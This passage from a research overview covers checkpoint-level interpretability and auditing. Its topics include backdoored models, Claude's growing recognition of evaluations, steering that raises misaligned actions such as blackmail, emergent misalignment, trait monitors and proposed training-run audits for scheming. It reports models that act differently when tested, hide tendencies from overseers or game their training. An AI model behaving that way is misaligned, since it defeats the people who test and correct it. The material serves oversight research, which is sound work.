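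Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside inspector may not have. Crosscoders fitted to both models don't need the staged procedure, but they seem worse at finding a small hidden change. Bricken and colleagues report that a crosscoder found the sleeper-agent features but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* gives clearer evidence of this weakness, using a 360-million-parameter model that wrote vulnerable database code when its input contained "2024" and safe code when it contained "2023". An SAE fitted to the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40 on a measure of how well it isolated the trigger, mostly with no false positives, while crosscoders usually scored below 0.02.

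### What grew between snapshots of Claude

Developers have begun to use the same kind of comparison on models they release. The most detailed example is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which was published with the model and reports its test results. Anthropic fitted an SAE to the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it reconstructed other snapshots about equally well. Anthropic then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model to find the features whose average activation changed most on each of several sets of prompts.

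On ordinary pretraining documents, very little had changed. On random chat questions there were large changes, mostly in features for the formatting of a conversation. The surprise came from tests of misaligned behaviour, which tempt the model to do something harmful such as blackmail an employee or delete evidence. Four features of interest had grown on these tests:

- fake or suspicious content;
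- fictional content and entities;
- machine-generated text;
- the Rationalist movement and AI safety.

Anthropic interprets this as the model increasingly recognizing that the scenarios are tests. For one set of scenarios, it measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. But that set closely resembled scenarios used in training, so the model had many chances to learn what they look like.

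The features that shrank on the misbehaviour tests included one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak prompts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign of a real improvement in alignment. Good behaviour should carry over to real use if it comes from the weakening of harmful personas, but it may not if it comes from the model recognizing the test.

To find out whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed this recognition by steering against 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the four above, and the others came from pairs of contrasting prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 test prompts, the unmodified model said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Steering against any of the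 14 directions made it mention tests less. For some directions, the rate of misaligned actions rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Steering against ten random features reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions.

This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, though the effect is small and none of the SAE features represents only "being tested". A model that is less inclined to treat a scenario as fiction might act differently for reasons unrelated to evaluation. Anthropic concluded that recognition of tests had become more prominent during training and influenced some of the model's behaviour. It also noted that, even with this recognition suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. It called for more realistic tests and recommended making internal inspection a standard part of pre-release evaluation.

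The same document compares snapshots through their outputs as well. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between the token scores, or logits, of an earlier model and those of the final one:

$$\text{logit}_{amplified} = \text{logit}_{final} + \alpha\,(\text{logit}_{final} - \text{logit}_{earlier})$$

If a word scored 1 in the earlier model and 2 in the final one, it scores 3 when $\alpha = 1$. With this amplification, the model said more often, and earlier in its responses, that it was being tested. It also became blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The technique can make a rare tendency common enough to notice, and it doesn't require a dictionary of features.

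Anthropic looked at feature changes in Claude Opus 4.5 in two ways. It monitored hand-picked features during reinforcement learning and saw no substantial increase in those for evaluation awareness or deception. It also ranked all features by how much they had grown on the misbehaviour tests, and one for narrative storytelling came second or eighth on three of the tests. Anthropic says the significance is unclear, but that the model may increasingly treat the scenarios as stories or role-play. That would resemble the growth of the fiction feature in Sonnet 4.5. The two analyses used different text, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer who had watched only the hand-picked features would have had no reason to look at storytelling.

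This monitoring has since become more routine. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts during post-training and used SAE features to check them for concepts such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), deception and distress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

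In all of these comparisons, an SAE fitted to a single checkpoint can show that an existing feature has become more active, but it has no dictionary entry for a feature that forms later. A stable reconstruction error makes large omissions unlikely, but the SAE could still miss a rare feature, which would hardly affect the average error.

### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also have unintended effects on a model's behaviour well outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found the same effect with other datasets, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had no safety training. It also compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning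 and identified several that represent misaligned personas, including a toxic one.

If broad misbehaviour comes from a shift in a few directions, an inspector could find those directions in advance and watch them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to do this. Given a trait, such as "evil", and a description of it, the method generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of responses. Steering the model with this vector makes it show the trait, which confirms that the vector affects behaviour.

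The researchers worked mainly with evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the vectors both to track these traits during training and to predict which data would shift them. Some of the examples they flagged looked harmless to people and passed a language-model judge. For instance, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector.

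### Seven traits, measured every ten steps

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used this idea to monitor each checkpoint. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined them with 30 questions. They computed the trait's direction $d_t$ once, before fine-tuning, as the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts, scaled to length 1.

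At every tenth training step, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations into a vector $\bar{h}^{(k)}$, and calculated how far it had moved along each direction:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

Suppose the harmlessness direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activations go from (5, 5) to (4, 3). The projection onto that direction falls from 7.0 to 4.8, a drift of −2.2. Dividing the drift by the length of the original average vector, about 7.1, gives −0.31, which can be compared across models with very different activation sizes.

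Seven such numbers describe each checkpoint. For each model, the team fitted a random forest to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these numbers by averaging the predictions of many decision trees. To measure the true rate, the team had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to a standard set of questions. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned.

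The main experiment used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The team calibrated the monitors on four datasets and tested them on three others, which gave 468 test checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous:

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
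| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Top seven directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Replacing the traits with seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, made the random forest miss 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and using seven random directions made it miss 43.9%, so the choice of directions matters. The advantage over the other methods also depends on using a nonlinear model. Gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints and had an AUROC of 0.983, though it raised more false alarms (11.6%). With a linear model, the seven traits did slightly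 worse than the persona vector by AUROC, and clearly worse than the top seven directions of change, which can be found without naming any traits.

The low false-alarm rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from a dataset of number sequences that was designed to cause misalignment but barely affected these four models. In a harder test, the team fine-tuned each model once on dangerous advice about extreme sports and once on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations a long way (in Llama, 72% as far as the dangerous fine-tuning did). The monitors still raised false alarms at only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. This is the best evidence that they detect something more specific than the amount of change.

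Most of the drift was along a single direction that combined less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Two Llama runs that had moved equally far along it ended with misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%, so distance along that direction was not enough to tell a safe checkpoint from a dangerous one.

### Does the internal signal come first?

The internal monitor generally didn't fire before the model began to misbehave, which is when a warning would be most valuable. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run more demanding behavioural tests.

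This is partly because they fitted the monitor to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a perfect monitor would cross the threshold exactly when behaviour did. A monitor fitted to the rate ten or twenty steps later might give more warning, and the saved activations would be enough to test this. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, which hints that it could work.

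Abrupt changes are also harder to track. Under LoRA, the drift built up over roughly 60 steps. When all the weights were updated instead, the drift reached its full size within ten steps, by the first measurement. The monitors still ranked those checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.93, but missed more than a fifth of the dangerous ones at the old threshold. Seeing such a change happen would require saving checkpoints much more often.

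*Emergent Misalignment*, a conference paper, scored Qwen2.5-7B at every checkpoint of fine-tuning on flawed medical and mathematical data and found that hallucination rose early. In the medical runs, it spiked before malicious answers appeared. The paper measured outputs, not activations, but its results suggest that a trait monitor might give earlier warning if it also tracked hallucination, which was not among the seven traits.

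### Directions that go out of date

A monitor that uses fixed directions assumes that those directions keep their meaning as the model changes. This seems reasonable over a short LoRA run but not over a model's whole training, as measurements on OLMo 3 7B show.

Researchers computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of that model, from the first step of pretraining to the finished assistant. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations for harmful prompts in each of seven categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime, and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. The directions fell into three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. They were much more similar within groups than between them. One of the sharpest changes came between the base model and the first fine-tuned version. The checkpoints were unevenly spaced,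 which could exaggerate some changes, but this one appeared in every category.

All seven categories changed in nearly the same way at the same time. The average position of the harmless prompts moved with them, so much of the change probably reflects a general reorganization of the activations and has little to do with harm. The categories never merged into one direction. Privacy violation stayed furthest from the rest, although fine-tuning brought it somewhat closer.

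Most of this was not visible in accuracy scores, because the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. The test prompts shared vocabulary with the prompts that defined the directions, and rewording the test prompts reduced the early scores to about 0.6–0.8. Steering the finished assistant with the directions was more informative. Directions from the earliest checkpoints could not control its refusals and made it incoherent at full strength. Those from about step 100,000 onward had a modest effect, and those from post-training checkpoints had a much stronger one. Refusing is not the same as recognizing harm, so steering tests recognition only indirectly, but the results suggest that an auditor should recompute a direction after each stage of training.

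Nghiem and colleagues found similar limits. Random-forest monitors calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. A monitor calibrated on a clean model also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not fix this, since drift from the starting point gives little information about how misaligned the model already was.

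A trait vector can become less accurate even if the weights don't change. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed trait vectors while prompts made the model play different characters, and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different vector for each character. Probes based on the default assistant may therefore work worst when the model is playing another character, which is when an inspector most needs them.

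In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found more stability. They mapped personality traits in aligned models and in versions corrupted by fine-tuning, and the traits were arranged very similarly in both. These results may be compatible, because if all the directions rotate together, the relations between them stay the same while every saved vector becomes less accurate.

### Choosing the traits in advance

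Trait monitoring can only detect changes along directions that someone thought to include. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) expanded the usual handful of persona vectors to 53 traits, but this still depends on a predefined list.

It is also hard to predict which traits will be useful. When Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, a monitor using only the honesty direction missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. Yet a set of three traits that had looked most dependable on the calibration data (harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking) missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama. The most useful traits also differed from model to model. A trait's name is therefore a poor guide to what the monitor detects, and a drop along the "honesty" direction doesn't establish that a model has become less honest. Ranking all SAE features by how much they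 changed, as Anthropic did, removes the need to choose traits in advance, but someone then has to work out what the top-ranked features mean.

Developers can also use these directions to shape training. Anthropic's persona-vector researchers added the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so fitting the data required less change to the weights in that direction. This limited the shift toward the trait with little or no loss of general ability, whereas steering against the trait after training made the model less capable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, stopped fine-tuning from strengthening a fixed set of features that control misalignment, and reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six domains. But when training acts on the same signal that a monitor reads, the model may learn to produce the behaviour another way, and a low reading would no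 longer be good evidence that the behaviour is absent.

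## Proposals to audit checkpoints as well as the final model

Anthropic could compare checkpoints of Claude because it had saved them and could choose when to inspect the model. Several proposals would make inspection during training routine, and some would give outsiders the same access. The proposals differ in what inspectors are expected to find and in how much the inspection depends on being able to read a network's internals.

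### From research advice to a safety programme

The simplest proposal is to repeat any analysis of a trained model on several intermediate checkpoints. Interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra recommends this in the essay *Interpretability Creationism*, whose title compares studying only finished models to explaining animals without evolution. A structure in a finished network might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that was never useful.

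In Saphra's own research, for example, text classifiers fine-tuned with different random seeds fell into distinct clusters that generalized differently. Checkpoints ruled out the possibility that one cluster was just an earlier stage that every run would eventually leave, because models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued.

Saphra does not think watching training can replace experiments, and accepts that some simple claims, such as what a neuron responds to, need no training history. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives class-selective neurons as an example of a possible vestige, and says image networks improve when experimenters stop these neurons from developing. The ResNet-50 results complicate this example, because suppressing selectivity did lasting harm, but only if the suppression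 began in the first epoch. These neurons may be useful early and dispensable later, which still supports the advice to examine the network both early and late in training.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research plan from July 2023, applied the idea to safety and became the agenda of a research group called Timaeus. The plan's working hypothesis is that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions that researchers can organize their study of the whole network around them. They would detect each transition, find the weights involved, and work out how the new structure fits with what was already there. Evaluators would then know when and where to look, and developers might prevent a dangerous capability from forming or stop the training run. Transitions matter for safety because observers can't extrapolate to a sudden change as they can to a gradual one.

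The plan lists four ways it could fail, and later experiments bear on all of them:

- Transitions might be too rare, with most structure forming gradually. Many of Pythia's features did rise slowly, although most began to form at about the same time.
- They might be too frequent to sort through. In the code model that Wilam studied, the neurons' response profiles never stopped changing.
- They might be too large, so that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network each time. The turning point near step 1,000 in Pythia comes uncomfortably close to this.
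- They might be too isolated to add up to an understanding of the final model. Here the evidence is more encouraging, since some induction heads seem to develop into function vector heads.

The programme's central measurement, the local learning coefficient, has also supported only modest conclusions. In the title of an early version of the programme's main transformer study, the geometry of the loss "drives" development. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), no longer has that verb in its title and describes "suggestive evidence" of a link between the two.

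Kendiukhov argues for moving the main safety effort from audits after training to governance during it, and likens analyzing a finished model to an autopsy. The comparison goes too far, because a developer that finds a fault in a finished model can still retrain it or decline to release it.

### Defects that might be visible only during construction

A different argument is that some faults may be impossible to find in a finished model. Cryptographers have shown how to plant a backdoor in certain kinds of network so that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with full access to the weights. If ordinary training produced a fault that was equally well hidden, the only way to find it might be to observe it forming during training.

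In a small experiment, researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and recorded how much every training example changed every weight. They then looked for text shared by the examples that caused the largest changes. The weights of one neuron changed sharply on passages containing "war". Removing that neuron changed the model's prediction in 56% of the cases where it predicted "war" either before or after the removal. The neuron's activations alone did not reveal this role.

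So a training history can contain information that activations don't show. But the method worked poorly in the first layer, where it flagged only about 2% of the tokens whose predictions changed, and it wasn't tested on a deliberately hidden defect. The cryptographic result also supports checkpoint audits less than it seems to, because in one well-known construction the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training and otherwise trains honestly. The intermediate checkpoints would probably show no sign of tampering either.

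Complete histories are also impractical for large models. The experiment used about 882 gigabytes to record fewer than a million weights. At two bytes per number, the same record for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would take about two billion gigabytes, while its 154 checkpoints take about 2,100. Inspectors of large models will have to work with checkpoints, which show what changed between two steps but not which training examples caused the change.

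### Training-run assessments

Under the most detailed proposal, from 2026, independent third parties would carry out training-run assessments. The assessors would examine how a developer turned a pretrained model into a finished product, with access to intermediate checkpoints, training data and records of the developer's decisions.

These audits are mainly meant to catch scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Scheming would be hard to detect in the final model if the model misbehaved only when it would not be caught and if its reasoning were too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. Proponents expect scheming to be easier to detect in earlier checkpoints. A model that had only recently begun to game its training would probably have to reason about doing so in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering.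 It would also sometimes misbehave where its developers could see. Further training would then remove the visible misbehavior and shorten the reasoning, but might leave the tendency to scheme intact.

The proposal divides the work by what the assessor examines:

| Assessment | What the assessor examines | What it might establish |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Answers and chains of thought from intermediate checkpoints | Whether a tendency appeared and later disappeared from view |
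| Data inspection | Fine-tuning examples, reinforcement-learning tasks and rewards, and the model's attempts at those tasks | Whether training rewarded the tendency, and where it came from |
| Process review | The developer's record of warning signs and its responses | How much the developer trained away the evidence |

Checkpoint evaluations could start at once. In the easiest version, the assessor sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the transcripts. It would be more useful to let the assessor query the checkpoints and follow up on odd results. Data inspections are harder because they expose trade secrets. A pilot inspection could cover an old training run, or only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

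A process review covers how a developer responded to problems during training, which neither the data nor the checkpoints would show. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning, adds training examples with more pleasant reasoning, and repeats this whenever the problem returns. Each response might be sensible, but together they select for a model that no longer produces alarming reasoning, whether or not it has changed in any other way.

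Proponents give three reasons for involving outsiders. Developers concentrate on faults that make the product worse, but well-hidden scheming might not make it worse. Developers also can't publish the sensitive records that would support a reassuring conclusion. Finally, an outside group can use what it learns at one company when it assesses the next.

The proposal depends on a chain of assumptions. It estimates a chance of about 50%, or somewhat higher, that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards. Its evidence is partly indirect, such as public reports that models increasingly reason about how their training tasks are graded. On one set of tests for covert actions, GPT-5.6 also mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Its reasoning may have become hidden, as the proposal suggests, or may simply have changed. Nobody has yet seen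 a model become a competent schemer in ordinary training, so nobody knows whether the expected early signs would appear.

The argument is stronger for defects that someone plants deliberately. A developer might train a model to favour a particular client, or to hide an ability until a user enters a password. Auditors testing the finished model would have to guess the trigger, but the training data would probably contain it.

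None of these assessments requires reading a model's features or circuits. Better interpretability tools would make intermediate checkpoints more informative, but proponents say most of the need for these assessments would disappear if interpretability could reliably detect a schemer in the final model.

### What early inspection could add, and what it would cost

For most purposes, the final model is the one to test because it is the one people will use. If an intermediate checkpoint often used slurs but the final model never does, the checkpoint's behavior doesn't matter to users. Inspecting checkpoints helps only with properties that are hard to verify in the final model and easier to verify earlier in training.

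One such property could be an ability that is still developing. Its mechanism may form before the behaviour improves, as happened in the addition network and the fact-recall model, so tests of outputs can date the ability too late. If dangerous abilities develop the same way, measuring the model's internals could give developers time to act. But the trait monitor for fine-tuning seldom fired before the model became dangerous, and later training reverses some early structures, such as the recall model's first attention patterns.

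Checkpoints can also help locate when a behaviour appeared. Suppose a developer saves the model every 1,000 steps, and a behaviour is absent at step 40,000 but present at step 104,000. The developer can test the middle checkpoint, then repeatedly test the middle of whichever half contains the change. Six tests narrow the change to one 1,000-step interval, and the developer can then examine only the data and weight changes from that interval.

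This search works best if the behaviour appears once and stays. If it comes and goes, six tests will still find a change, but perhaps not the one that produced the final behaviour. The cause may also be earlier data that prepared the model to learn the behaviour later. A mechanism found at one checkpoint may be gone by the next, as with the name-mover head in Pythia-160M, so an explanation of an intermediate checkpoint would need to be checked again on the final one.

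Auditing earlier checkpoints has a particular advantage when the final model can recognize tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did, because an earlier checkpoint might behave more naturally. If the earlier checkpoint misbehaves and the final model does not, training may have removed the tendency or taught the model when to hide it. The earlier checkpoint shows an inspector which behaviour to look for, but comparing the two doesn't establish which happened. The inspector would also have to test the final model in other ways, for example by suppressing its recognition of tests and seeing whether the old behaviour returns.

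Saphra describes the overhead of checking extra checkpoints as very small. That is fair for rerunning an automatic analysis on public checkpoints, and storage costs little compared with training. But dictionaries and directions found at one checkpoint may not fit a later one, so each checkpoint may need new ones, and someone has to read the results. Examining eight checkpoints by hand could take nearly eight times as long as examining one.

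Proponents of training-run assessments point out that outsiders can work while training continues, so the release need not wait. This saves time only if nobody has to act on the findings during training. If an assessment of step 50,000 takes a month and the run has finished by then, the findings can inform the release decision but come too late to change the run. Pausing the run until the assessment is finished would allow changes, but it would delay both training and release.

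### The trouble with predicting the past

Barez and colleagues stress that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers derived the progress measures for modular addition from the algorithm the trained network had learned, and they matched changes in the local learning coefficient to known events only after training.

Hindsight affects which cases researchers study as well as what they measure. They usually start with an ability that emerged and look for its precursors. They less often collect all the similar internal changes that were not followed by a new ability. A precursor could appear before every known case of an ability and still be a poor warning sign, because it might appear just as often when the ability doesn't follow.

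Some work comes closer to forecasting. Barez and colleagues cite research that uses smaller models and partly trained checkpoints to predict which training sequences a large model will memorize. They also describe a model that predicted future reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82, using signs such as the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model had drifted, and how varied its outputs were. These signals are useful, but using them doesn't require understanding what the network computes.

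A prospective test of an internal monitor could work as follows:

1. Researchers develop the monitor on old training runs, then fix its threshold and the period that each forecast covers.
2. They start new runs with different seeds, data and model sizes, without knowing which ones will develop the behaviour.
3. At each checkpoint they record a forecast before anyone runs the behavioural tests. A forecast might be a 30% chance that more than 6% of answers will be misaligned within the next 2,000 steps.
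4. A separate team compares the forecasts with what happens, and with simpler forecasts based on the loss and on past behaviour.

The comparison in the last step matters because behaviour often follows a trend that is easy to extrapolate. An internal monitor is worth using only if it predicts something that extrapolation doesn't.

Repeated checks also multiply false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2% of safe checkpoints and examines eight in each run. If its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in

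$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$$

of safe runs. Now take 100 runs, 10 of which become dangerous, and suppose the monitor catches 9 of those. It will also flag about 13 or 14 of the 90 safe runs, so most of its alarms will be false. In practice, errors within a run are probably related, which would lower the total, and only a test on complete runs would show by how much.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. In the memorization forecasts, a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss results in a full model that leaks private text, so it makes sense to tolerate false alarms. Stopping a frontier training run is far more expensive, so a developer might reasonably use the same monitor to order more tests but not to halt training.

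### From warning to intervention

A warning helps only if someone has decided what to do about it. Barez and colleagues set out a loop with four steps:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints.
2. Define its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
3. Intervene when it does, for example by changing the data, adding a constraint, or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
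4. Re-evaluate the model, and keep checking that the problem does not return.

Researchers have demonstrated each of the four steps separately. Persona vectors come closest to covering all of them, but only for fine-tuning and in fairly small models. According to Barez and colleagues, no published system runs the whole loop at scale.

The range is hard to set in advance because the meaning of a reading can change during training, as it did for the harmfulness directions in OLMo 3. A limit that suits one stage may therefore be wrong for the next. But a limit chosen after seeing the reading is of little use, because a developer under pressure to finish can find a reason to continue.

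The last step is necessary because interventions have side effects. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorize more of what remained. Testing only for the deleted information would have made the intervention look successful.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint carries a less obvious risk. Suppose the cause of a problem is still present, and each attempt to retrain from that point produces the problem again. If an audit detects it 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is

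$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

A developer that keeps retrying until a model passes the audit could end up with one that still has the problem. If the fifth attempt passes, an outside reviewer would need to see the four failed attempts as well.

### What developers and governments ask for now

By late 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and notes that new laws increasingly include such frameworks in their reporting requirements. What a company writes in its framework can therefore affect the standards others hold it to.

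OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. This requirement works only if someone measures the model's capabilities before training ends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases its risk assessments on model evaluations, outside research, expert advice, and experience with deployed models. It describes using risk modelling to decide how to evaluate models before deployment.

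In August 2026, OpenAI showed that safety concerns can delay training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while staff trained and evaluated smaller models to gather more evidence of alignment. Managers chose to put evaluation before further training; the delays were not triggered automatically by a measurement leaving its set range.

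A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is an organized argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this practice an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify it.

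OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It emphasises containing the model during research, while testing its alignment and monitoring its behaviour become central when staff begin to use it. A review can stop an unsafe model from reaching more people, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to compare checkpoints from the preceding training run.

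Most of this evidence is behavioural, but some is internal. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that read a model's activations, and that an alert halts the process if nobody clears it within 30 minutes. The activations are evidence of what the model is doing at that moment. Comparing how its features change over training is a different task, which Anthropic has already tried on Claude.

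In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on the company's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal published two months earlier by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that such assessments run continuously and that assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter. This schedule would guarantee regular scrutiny, but a short fine-tuning run could begin and end between two reports.

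The British government's AI Security Institute is seeking voluntary agreement and states that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warns that risks now emerge during development and sets out practices that could later inform technical standards.

### Choosing eight checkpoints

An auditor with time to examine eight checkpoints of Pythia-160M must include the final model. The auditor should also include step 0, because some scores are high even in an untrained network. The other six could be evenly spaced, spaced by a constant ratio, or placed on either side of changes that a quick screen has already found.

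Earlier experiments on this model found three changes that a checkpoint audit could target. Most of the model's features begin to form around step 1,000. One attention head copies names from about step 2,000 to step 14,000 and then stops. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, layer 11 loses nearly all the features that an SAE can find.

| Spacing | Steps examined | Gap around step 1,000 | Checkpoints that catch the name-copying head | Gap during the layer 11 collapse |
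|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0; 20,000; 41,000; 61,000; 82,000; 102,000; 123,000; 143,000 | 20,000 steps | None | About 20,000 steps |
| Logarithmic | 0; 64; 256; 1,000; 3,000; 11,000; 40,000; 143,000 | At most 2,000 steps | Two | 103,000 steps |
| Around changes | 0; 512; 2,000; 10,000; 20,000; 80,000; 120,000; 143,000 | About 1,500 steps | One or two | 40,000 steps |

If checkpoints are evenly spaced, the whole early reorganization falls between two consecutive ones. An auditor would miss that the head had ever copied names, because it started and stopped doing so before step 20,000. Even spacing does best on the late collapse, where logarithmic spacing leaves more than two-thirds of training unexamined. Logarithmic spacing suits pretraining only if the important changes come early.

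Placing checkpoints around changes gives reasonable coverage of all three, but the example makes this approach look better than it would in a real audit, because the changes were already known. An auditor would have to find them first, perhaps by measuring the loss and the spread of each layer's activations at all 154 checkpoints. Those measurements would probably reveal the collapse in layer 11, but they could easily miss the head that stopped copying names, since the model's performance hardly changed.

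The developer also has to save the right checkpoints before anyone knows which ones matter. Course notes from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describe induction scores rising sharply over about 50 million tokens. That is only about 24 steps at Pythia's batch size, so the published Pythia checkpoints could not show what happened during such a change.

A developer can therefore decide separately which checkpoints to save and which to inspect. The developer could save often, delete most of the copies once a quick screen finds nothing unusual, and keep more of them where something changes. The auditor could commit to six of the eight inspections in advance, for example at steps 0, 256, 1,000, 6,000, 29,000 and 143,000, and hold two back for changes that the screen finds. In Pythia-160M, those two could be one before the collapse and one after it. If the screen missed the collapse,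 the auditor would still have the final checkpoint, where layer 11 has almost no features left to find.
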